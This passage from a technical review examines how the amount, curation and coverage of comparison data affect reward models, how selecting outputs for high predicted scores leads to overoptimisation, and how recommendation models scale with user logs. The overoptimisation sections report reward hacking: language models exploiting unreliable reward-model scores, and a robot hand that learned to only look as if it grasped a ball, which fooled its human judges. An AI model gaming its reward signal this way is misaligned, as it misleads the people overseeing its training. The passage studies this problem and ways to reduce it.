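Mathematics data do not always transfer in this way. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, then tested them on other subjects. An explicit reward model calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one uses the change in the probability that the language model gives to the exact words of the response. The table gives average accuracy in percent for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

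| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | The same mathematics dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General requests and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

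After training on mathematics alone, both types performed close to chance on other subjects. The StackExchange model had far more varied answers to learn from, and correct solutions in the other dataset may share some simple feature that separates them from incorrect ones. The models and the amounts of data also differ, so the two experiments don't isolate the reason. But they show that knowing a dataset contains only mathematics is little help in predicting how well it will transfer.

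The explicit models did almost 9 points worse on the same UltraFeedback responses after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased them or translated them into French or Spanish. These changes should not have affected which response was better, but they may have removed some real differences in quality, so part of the drop may be unavoidable.

Razin and colleagues showed that the implicit models' problem comes from how they calculate scores. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. On paraphrases of these responses, explicit models were always right, while implicit models were right about 2% of the time. In the implicit models, raising the probability of one wording of agreement had lowered the probability of others. More varied wording might have corrected this, but more comparisons of the same eight responses would not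 have.

How accurate a reward model appears can also depend on which model wrote the responses. Wang and colleagues examined a programming test with answers by four language models. In the pairs by Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the correct answer was usually the shorter one, with a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness. For the other three models, the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.05. A reward model that learned from Haiku's answers to favour short code could therefore look accurate until a developer used it on another model's answers. The researchers removed Haiku's answers from the test.

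### Curated comparisons and accumulated ones

A developer who wants more comparisons can combine the many public datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 sources. Pukdee and colleagues used one of the resulting Skywork AI models to supply the correct answers for their experiment on connectivity.

In an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million comparisons, training on 12 million uncurated ones did not improve on the seed model, which had learned from a small, carefully chosen set. When the researchers curated the data, accuracy rose steadily as they added more. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons (1.8% of the 16 million), scored higher on average across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

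This failure probably occurred because many labels were wrong in a consistent way, or because the comparisons repeated what the seed model had already learned. Random mistakes in the labels would not explain it, because even if a fifth of the labels were reversed at random, 12 million comparisons would still contain roughly as much information as 4 million clean ones.

Curation had two stages. In the first, people labelled a small set of comparisons, and the researchers looked for the ones the current reward model got wrong. They then searched the public data for similar comparisons and had several language models label them, using the closest human judgements as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage checked the labels of the remaining tens of millions of comparisons, and language models decided many of the cases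 where the reward model disagreed with the label.

The process changed which comparisons the data covered as well as their labels, because it deliberately added comparisons like those the model got wrong. Liu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each part separately in the first of the eight rounds. Having language models check the labels raised the average score by only 0.1 points without human examples, and by a further 0.9 points when the models were shown similar human judgements. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points.

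The time and tools that people had mattered a great deal. The researchers gave the same annotators three similar subsets of the data to label under different conditions:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the seed model, in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good response needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules | 3.2 |

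The subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance. The last gain is much larger, and it came from judging each comparison more carefully. A quick judgement of which answer looks better is a poor guide to which one is correct. But if the goal is to predict quick judgements, the careful labels may be the wrong ones, just as the choices of attentive laboratory participants poorly predict those of hurried online workers.

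### What curation selects for

Wang and colleagues give a reason to be wary of this kind of filtering. They removed StackExchange comparisons in which the votes contradicted an existing reward model, then trained a new model on only the removed comparisons. The new model ranked about 80% to 84% of RewardBench's pairs in the wrong order, whereas a model trained on noise should get half wrong. Wang and colleagues interpret the removed votes as genuine preferences that conflict with the others, and argue against discarding them.

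The experiment does not support that reading, because the result would be the same if the votes were noise. The filter removes the comparisons whose labels contradict the reward model's judgement, so a model trained on them learns to contradict the reward model. The remaining comparisons all have the label the reward model would have given them, so filtering brings the new model's preferences closer to the reward model's, as Wang and colleagues also conclude.

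The same reasoning applies to Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues report that reversing the labels of discarded comparisons and adding them back improved accuracy at every stage. The original labels could have been mistakes, or they could have reflected a different standard from the curators'. Either way, reversing them makes the data more uniform, which helps on tests with correct answers but could hide real disagreement between people on matters of taste.

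Votes by the general public are a partial check, because nobody filtered them to match the curators' standard. The table compares the scores, in percent, of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models with the best earlier results that Liu and colleagues list.

| Test | Best earlier result | 26 million curated comparisons | With reversed discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
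| Chatbot Arena votes | 67.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench, when style favours the wrong answer | 62.8 | 86.5 | 93.5 |

On this evidence, curation also made the model much better at predicting ordinary people's preferences. But all the Skywork figures come from the developer, and a 12-point gain on Chatbot Arena votes is surprising when many kinds of reward models and language model judges had levelled off at about 68%. Some of the gain may come from overlap with the test, because public datasets can contain conversations from the same website. The best way to find out would be to test the model on new votes, which Frick and colleagues note they can collect at any time.

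As with Psych-101, the starting model matters. Trained on the same 26 million comparisons, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward models scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 when based on Llama 3.1 and 78.2% when based on Qwen3. The smallest Qwen3-based model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61.3%.

### Learning without human comparisons

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid human labels entirely. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* creates comparisons from ordinary web text by splitting documents into beginnings and endings. The model presumably learns to score a document's real ending above an alternative.

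*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* reports that training on 11 million tokens of mathematics text raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points on average, and by up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. Accuracy also improved on safety and general requests, which the text was not about. As with the StackExchange votes, what the model learned from a narrow subject applied more widely. The gains were probably easier to achieve because a pretrained language model already represents much of what distinguishes a good response and only needs to learn to base its score on that.

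*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) supports that explanation with a model that judges descriptions of images. Training leaves the language model fixed and adjusts only a few thousand weights, which combine the features in one of its layers into a score. Each training pair consists of a web caption and a deliberately altered version of it. Human labels are used only to choose the layer. On three benchmarks, the largest version matched or beat GPT-4o, and using the chosen layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points. A few thousand weights could hardly store much knowledge of what people like, so most of it must have been in the language model already.

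These methods still need people to define the goal. Someone decides how to alter the captions, and those alterations determine which faults the model learns to penalise. If nobody makes a caption rude, nothing in the training pairs teaches the model to penalise rudeness. Web text also can't show how people who disagree would each judge a response, so on matters of taste a developer still has to ask them.

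### What held-out accuracy leaves untested

Developers have often chosen reward models by their RewardBench scores. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently come with better results on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared the same base model or had very similar training data, so models that seem to have succeeded independently may share the same strengths and weaknesses.

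Harder benchmarks are more informative. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they picked from sets of 16. The correlation was lower for following precise instructions and for factual questions about lesser-known subjects. Who labels a benchmark also matters. *Cheems* (2025) compared 26 open reward models on a Chinese benchmark labelled by humans. Scores on this benchmark predicted the quality of the responses the models picked, in both Chinese and English, better than scores on benchmarks labelled by GPT-4o.

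The link is much weaker for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its scores and the quality of the responses that personalised reward models picked, compared with 0.09 for existing benchmarks. The exact values suggest that the comparison involved only six reward models, too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

Average accuracy also hides a reward model's weakest subject. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model, then had people compare the copies' responses. A reward model's lowest scores across categories such as mathematics and easy prompts predicted the human ratings better than its average score did. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit any subject where the reward model is unreliable. If so, a developer who can pay for another 10,000 comparisons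 should collect them in the worst category, even if that barely raises the average.

Two reward models can have the same overall accuracy but differ in which errors they catch. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* split its altered captions into two halves and trained a model on each. The two models tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at recognising hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that are not in the image. When the researchers retrained the reward model on captions from the system it was meant to improve, using labels from an automatic checker, that system hallucinated less, even though the reward model's score fell on every benchmark.

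## What happens when outputs are selected for a high predicted score

Developers usually train a reward model to select outputs. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. That response's score is usually too high, and the error tends to grow with N.

Suppose the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds to each score an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of ten responses scores 2.2 above the mean on average, but its true quality is only 1.1 above. With a thousand responses, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. For any number of responses, on average half of the selected response's lead is error. Going from ten to a thousand therefore roughly doubles how much the model overrates the selected response, but its true quality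 still rises.

For true quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest scores. Suppose a second reward model scores almost every response perfectly, but one response in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it a higher score than any unflawed response. The true quality of these flawed responses is 2 below average. The model still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The top-scoring response has an average true quality of 1.5 when chosen from ten responses and 2.1 when chosen from a hundred. With a thousand, the average drops to −0.1, no better than picking at random, because 63% of sets of that size contain a flawed response.

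The second example is closer to what happens with real reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) explains that a larger N brings in more responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, some of which score highly because of formatting or other surface patterns. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which increasing selection by an imperfect score must eventually lower true quality. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation.

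Researchers compare amounts of selection by optimisation pressure, which is how far the selected outputs have moved from the language model's original ones. They usually measure it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in nats. For best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.4 nats for ten responses, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. Developers can also apply pressure through reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

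### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of selected responses, and asking people to judge them all would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then selected responses with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

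As pressure increased, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold scores closely followed the formula

gold reward = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. A proxy with half the β has a peak twice as high, and reaches it at four times the pressure. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced β*d* with β ln *d*.

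Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, since independent errors like those in the first example would only slow the rise. Larger proxies had a lower β and were therefore more robust. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

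With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how α and β changed with the amount of data. They showed that the benefit came from new information and not from longer training, since four times as many comparisons helped substantially while going through the same comparisons four times changed nothing. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out error are equally robust, whether they reached it through a larger model or more data.

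A gold model is one judge with consistent standards, so it can't represent disagreement between people. It also can't reveal cases where people's judgements are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human comparisons to look as if it were grasping a ball, because that fooled the people judging it. Selecting outputs that score highly under a perfect copy of those people's judgements would have produced the same trick.

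### How data and pressure combine

Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the effect of data. They imagine a universe of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share *p* of these responses suitable. A developer has *M* comparisons and can apply optimisation pressure of up to *K* nats. The gain is the average reward of the chosen responses minus that of the original ones, and the researchers prove that

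gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit.

The term for *K* limits how much any selection can raise the average reward, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. Before selection, the chosen response's reward is a random draw from the normal distribution. Selection can raise the average only by making some responses more likely and others less likely, and *K* limits how far these probabilities can move. The smallest change that raises the average of a normal distribution by *g* has a KL divergence of *g*²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to *K* gives a maximum gain of σ√(2*K*), so doubling the maximum gain requires quadrupling *K*.

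The term for *M* follows from counting responses. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are suitable. With independent rewards, the developer can only expect every other response to be average, so the best choice is the top one among those 2*pM*. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln(2*pM*)), because extreme values are so rare that each further improvement takes far more draws than the last. This argument doesn't depend on how reliable the labels are, so the limit is the same for noisy comparisons.

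Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get fairly close to the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer could compare every pair among 774 responses, which uses about 299,000. If the labels are reliable and all the responses are suitable, this identifies the best of the 774, whose reward is about 3.2σ above average, compared with the upper limit of 5.2σ. As data and pressure grow, the method reaches at least 71% of the limit, and noise does not change this percentage, because each response is compared so many times that its share of wins reliably indicates its rank.

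Because of the logarithm inside the square root, additional data raises the data-limited bound very little. If *p* is 1, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises it by about 8%. If only one response in 1,000 suits any given prompt, the same increase raises it by 17%, from a lower starting point. The formula also suggests a limit on how hard to optimise, since pressure beyond about ln(*pM*) brings no further gain. The pressure from best-of-N also grows with the logarithm of N, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from roughly ten times as many responses.

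According to this formula, the gain levels off under too much pressure but never falls. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score and is never selected by mistake. A neural network extrapolates to such responses and can give them very high scores. A developer who goes past the limit with a real reward model therefore risks losing part of the gain as well as wasting effort.

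### Testing the square-root-logarithm law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training datasets ranged from two to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena visitors, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The researchers then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any N. They fitted four curves to the results, each with two free parameters. The table shows the share of the variation (R²) that each curve explains for best-of-N.

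| Proxy and labels | √(ln *M*) | ln *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The noise reversed about a third of the labels. A mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning gave nearly the same results as best-of-N.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm and the square root of the logarithm fit about equally well, but the square root of the logarithm did significantly better for the two larger proxies when labels had no noise. The choice between them makes little practical difference. If the curves continued, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under the square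 root of the logarithm, and 37% under the plain logarithm. The 8% from the bound is smaller because it is a share of the whole bound at 300,000 comparisons. As a share of its increase between 600 and 300,000, the bound with *p* = 1 would rise by about 31%.

A more serious limitation is that Aouad and colleagues increased *M* by adding prompts. The largest dataset had 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but also 500 times as many prompts, so much of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts. To find out, researchers could keep all 1,000 prompts and vary the number of comparisons for each from one to 300. If the reward barely changed, a developer could collect far fewer comparisons per prompt.

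The good fit is also weak evidence for the mechanism in the proof. None of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons, so if rewards were independent, the proxies could not have improved on a random choice. They succeeded because a neural network can apply what it learns about one response to others. The theory represents this only loosely, through *p*. The researchers also used the gold scores on the test prompts to pick the best N for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model could not do. No people took part, so the experiment measures how quickly small models learn to imitate a large one.

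### Fresh comparisons on selected outputs

In the example of the rare flaw, one in 1,000 random responses is flawed, but 63% of the winners from sets of 1,000 are. A thousand comparisons between random responses would include about two flawed ones. If the developer compared winners instead, most comparisons would include at least one, and the reward model would quickly learn about the flaw. The developer can therefore use selection to find where data are missing.

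Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, using responses from the language model optimised in the previous round. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. They then trained a new proxy and optimised the language model again.

In one version, each proxy learned only from the latest round, so the amount of data stayed constant. The fourth proxy was still far more robust than the first. Under strong optimization pressure, beyond about 200 nats, the gold score stayed positive with the fourth proxy but fell below zero with the first. This is unusually direct evidence that the coverage of the data matters separately from its amount. The amount also helped, since a proxy trained on all four rounds together did best, especially between 50 and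 200 nats.

The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted roughly this slowdown from their formula. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain from dividing the same total optimisation into *k* rounds is proportional to ln *k*, so the second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting from the original language model each time was safest. When they kept training a language model that had already learned to exploit one proxy, a better proxy often could not repair it. Their models had only 70 to 410 million parameters, and their first dataset had only 1,000 comparisons, which left later rounds a lot of room to improve.

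Developers can also update the language model and the reward model continuously and choose which responses to compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a 9-billion-parameter language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). The language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model predicted the outcome of every pairing, and the system requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

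With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The difference reflects both the fresh responses and the choice of pairs. Part of the tenfold saving also arises because ordinary training improves so slowly with more data that even a slightly better method appears to save a lot of data.

Asghari and colleagues project that with a million labels their method would match ordinary training on a billion. That figure deserves little weight, because it extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested. A simulator based on another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied all the labels and judged the final responses. The simulator had learned from human feedback, but if the language model learned to satisfy the simulator's peculiarities, that would count as success. The law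 proposed by Aouad and colleagues does not rule out the projection, because their proof assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance.

### Getting more from the same comparisons

A developer who cannot collect more data can select less aggressively. One option, soft best-of-N, picks a response at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. It helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize KL divergence from the initial model instead. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier.

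Another approach is to identify which scores are unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random starting points. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An error in one proxy then cannot make a response win unless the others share it. In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses, neither method showed any overoptimisation. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

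Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles still needed a small KL penalty to fully prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the reward. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every amount of training data they tried, so the benefit adds to that of more comparisons. Ensembles can require little extra computation. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three scoring layers reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate networks.

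The proxies in an ensemble can share the same error because they all learn from the same comparisons. If longer responses won every training comparison, all five would probably favour a response that is far too long, and their agreement would make its score look reliable. Yu and colleagues instead penalise responses that look unusual, a simple form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues analysed. Yu's group trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, and the method subtracts its error from the reward model's score. Training the network takes prompts and responses but no human labels.

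The researchers used the method to choose among a 3-billion-parameter language model's answers to reasoning problems. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
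| Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and part of it on the other two tests. But choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. On BIG-Bench Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 was nearly always wrong, so giving the reward model's scores any weight made the choice worse.

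Choosing typical answers works well when the language model tends to be right, because correct solutions resemble one another more than mistakes do. But questions of preference often have no single correct answer. A penalty on unusual responses would also remove those that only a minority of users want, such as a religious reply to someone who is grieving.

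## Logs from services with millions of users

A video service scores thousands of clips by how likely a user is to watch them, shows the few with the highest scores, and records what the user does next. Other services similarly log purchases, searches, payments and viewing times. These records are easy to collect, because nobody has to answer a question, and there are enormous numbers of them. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, estimate that the number of user actions the largest platforms handle in a day is a few orders of magnitude larger than the number of words a language model processes in one or two months of training.

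### Predicting the next action

Zhai and colleagues at Meta treat a user's history as a sequence that alternates between items and responses. For example, a user might watch a cooking video, skip a news clip, and then like another cooking video. If the next item is a football clip, the model gives a probability to each possible response. Like Centaur, the model learns to predict each response from everything earlier in the history, so a user with 1,000 recorded responses supplies 1,000 training examples. The same kind of model can predict which item the user will next respond to positively, so that the service can pick a few candidates from a huge catalogue.

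Earlier recommendation models relied on thousands of hand-designed features, and most of these models improved little with more computation. The quality of the new models followed a power law in computation over a thousandfold range. But computation depends on both model size and the amount of data, so this curve doesn't show how much the data contributed.

### The LUMOS curve

In *LUMOS*, Nigam, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied only the data. They used four years of logs from 250 million users of Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform. Their model receives the match calendar and up to 360 daily summaries of a user's activity. It predicts 13 measures of behaviour, including session length, for each of the next seven days.

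They trained a model with a stated 7.23 million parameters on nine amounts of data, from 2,532 to 50,000 GB, and fitted this formula:

loss = 0.507 × *D*^(−0.048)

Each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about 3.3%, and the twentyfold increase cuts it by 13%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much data, if the formula held that far.

Nigam and colleagues suggest that the shallow slope may mean user behaviour takes fewer examples to learn than language does. But their smallest dataset was 2,532 GB, so the curve doesn't show whether the model could have learned most of what it did from far less data. Training on 1, 10 and 100 GB would test this. The slope would be equally shallow if the logs were repetitive, if the model were near the noise ceiling, or if it were too small to use more data.

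The formula also assumes that enough data would bring the loss to zero. If 0.25 of the loss were irreducible, the two ends of the fitted curve would imply an exponent of about 0.22 for the reducible part, and halving that part would take only about 25 times as much data. The nine data points are probably too few and too scattered to tell the two formulas apart.

The model does look very small for its data. The logs contain 1.7 trillion daily summaries, or about 235,000 for each parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) found that the best ratio for training on retail logs with a fixed computing budget was 344 events per parameter at the smallest budget and 36 at the largest. Retail events and daily summaries are different units, but the gap is huge. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that when a model is too small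 for its data, more data mostly repeats patterns that the model can't fully represent.

Nigam and colleagues also tried larger models and report an exponent of 0.152 for model size, three times the one for data. But their own losses imply an exponent of about 0.027. Going from 7.23 to 20.81 million parameters reduced the loss from 0.3347 to 0.3254, or 2.8%, while an exponent of 0.152 would have reduced it by 15%. The parameter counts are also doubtful, since the layer sizes listed for the smallest model imply roughly 50 million parameters. Model size may still have been the main limit, because even the largest model was tiny for so much data, but these results don't show that it was.

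### How a fixed model flattens the curve

The short-video platform Kuaishou varied both data and model size. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives this fit for models with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

loss = 0.42 + 502 / *N*^0.33 + 7.0 / *D*^0.19

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the first two terms add up to 0.68, which no amount of data can reduce. Raising the data from 32 to 130 billion tokens shrinks the third term by 23%, but the total loss by only 2.3%. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two totals would give an exponent of 0.017, even though the exponent in the data term is 0.19. The LUMOS exponent of 0.048 may be low for the same reason.

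The table compares published exponents for data. For text, it uses the unrounded exponent from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to train language models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives this exponent as about 0.285. Nigam and colleagues compare their result with 0.34, which is Chinchilla's exponent for model size. *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022) covers an older type of recommender.

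| Source | Exponent for data | Formula has a floor | Data needed to halve the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigam and colleagues | 0.048 | No | 1.9 million times |
| *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* | 0.09–0.12 | Yes | 320 to 2,200 times |
| *OpenOneRec Technical Report* | 0.19 | Yes | 41 times |
| Chinchilla (text) | 0.285 | Yes | 11 times |

All three exponents for behaviour are lower than the one for text, but the differences between them are partly due to differences in method. Kuaishou started from Qwen3 language models, which were already pretrained on text, and warns that its formula doesn't fully separate out the effect of that pretraining. In the older recommenders, the exponent hardly changed with model size. If that held for LUMOS, a larger model would have a lower floor but improve with more data at about the same rate.

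### More users or longer histories

In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used payment records from Alipay, a Chinese payment service, to measure separately the benefits of more users and longer histories. They trained models on the records and tested them on 50 sets of yes-or-no predictions in areas such as marketing and risk control. With 180 days of history per user, going from 10 million to 30 million users clearly helped, but going to 100 million added little. With 100 million users, 60 days of history were clearly better than 30, but 120 were only slightly better than 60.

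Dou and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since people make many of the same payments every month, but that is only part of the explanation. When they compressed each history into a short series of codes, accuracy kept improving at scales where it had flattened for the raw records. The raw records therefore contained useful information that the original model had not extracted.

Lower loss did not always mean better predictions. Doubling the model from 200 to 400 million parameters reduced its training loss but left accuracy almost unchanged. Brüel Gabrielsson varied how many alternatives a model had to tell apart from the user's real next action. At the smallest computing budget, the versions with lower loss tended to be worse at including that action among their top ten suggestions, but at a budget 1,000 times larger they were better.

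The value of a larger model also depends on what the service wants to predict. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, describe models that Netflix retrains on 2 trillion tokens of behaviour at a time. They kept the data fixed and increased the main part of the model from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored each prediction 1 if the title a user chose was at the top of the model's list, 1/2 if it was second, and so on. From the fitted curves, they estimate that larger models could raise the average score to at most about 0.31 for long-term taste and 0.60 for short-term engagement, which the largest models had nearly reached. The estimated limit was close to 1 for behaviour that depends mostly on timing and availability, such as when people watch a new release.

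### Results with live users

Platforms check their models in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the new system or the old one. In *LLaTTE*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained each version of a model for Meta's advertisements on 30 billion examples. The error fell steadily as the model and the user histories grew, and it fell faster when they added information about each item's content. *Kunlun* (2026) presents another design for Meta's advertisements.

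| Source | New system | Reported live gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | A sequence model with 1.5 trillion parameters | 12.4% on the platform's metrics |
| Xiong and colleagues | A larger model of each user's history | 4.3% more conversions, such as purchases |
| Nigam and colleagues | One model in place of several specialised ones | 3.15% more daily users |
| *Kunlun* | A more efficient design | 1.2% on the main metrics |

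None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the amount of data, because each one replaced the model. All four come from the companies that built the systems, and they use different metrics. Netflix's largest model did 22.5% better than its smallest at predicting the long-term taste of a million users, but this was a "shadow" test. The models made predictions alongside the live service without changing what anyone saw.

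Lower error does not translate into live gains at a fixed rate. Xiong and colleagues report that a system that reduced error by 0.25% raised conversions by 4.3%. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (2026) covers 34 updates to Meta's advertising models, with an average error reduction of 0.66% and a cumulative live gain of 0.36%. The benefit to the service therefore remains uncertain even when a scaling law predicts error accurately.

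### What the logs leave out

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter for *PsyMemBehav*. The logs record comments, likes and reposts, but not which posts each person saw, so a post that someone ignored looks the same as one they never saw. A model trained on these logs can predict which post a user will respond to when the user responds to something, but it can't learn when users will do nothing.

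A model's estimates can be badly distorted if the logs don't record what each user was shown. Suppose a travel site shows hotel A to 900,000 visitors and hotel B to 100,000, and 5% of each group book. A model trained only on the resulting 45,000 bookings for A and 5,000 for B will treat A as nine times as popular, and if the site uses those predictions, it will show B even less. A record of what each visitor saw would correct the estimate, because both hotels have a booking rate of 5%. But if the site had never shown B to anyone, even a complete record would contain no information about demand for it.

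A service also changes the behaviour recorded in its logs. Dream11 uses its predictions to decide which users get special offers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users with a certain pattern of activity would leave, and offers persuade 400 of them to stay. The next log will show only 200 leaving. A model trained on that log without a record of the offers will estimate the risk of leaving at 20% instead of 60%, and the company may stop making offers to users who would leave without them.

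Even very large logs contain few examples of each unusual choice. Brüel Gabrielsson's retail data had about 100 million distinct actions, many of which occurred only once or twice in training, while popular ones recurred hundreds or thousands of times. As with the funeral trips, a larger log helps little in predicting an unusual choice if almost all of its records concern other choices.

Information about the content of items can fill some of these gaps. Netflix's model uses descriptions of new titles to score them before anyone has watched them. *RecGPT* (2025) reports that more training data improved recommendations in every domain it evaluated, even though the model was not trained on those domains. This is better evidence of generalisation than a test on the same service, although the task was still to recommend the next item. The regular curves from Meta and Kuaishou show that raw logs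 can produce predictable scaling, although *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) argues that flaws in raw logs are the root obstacle to it.

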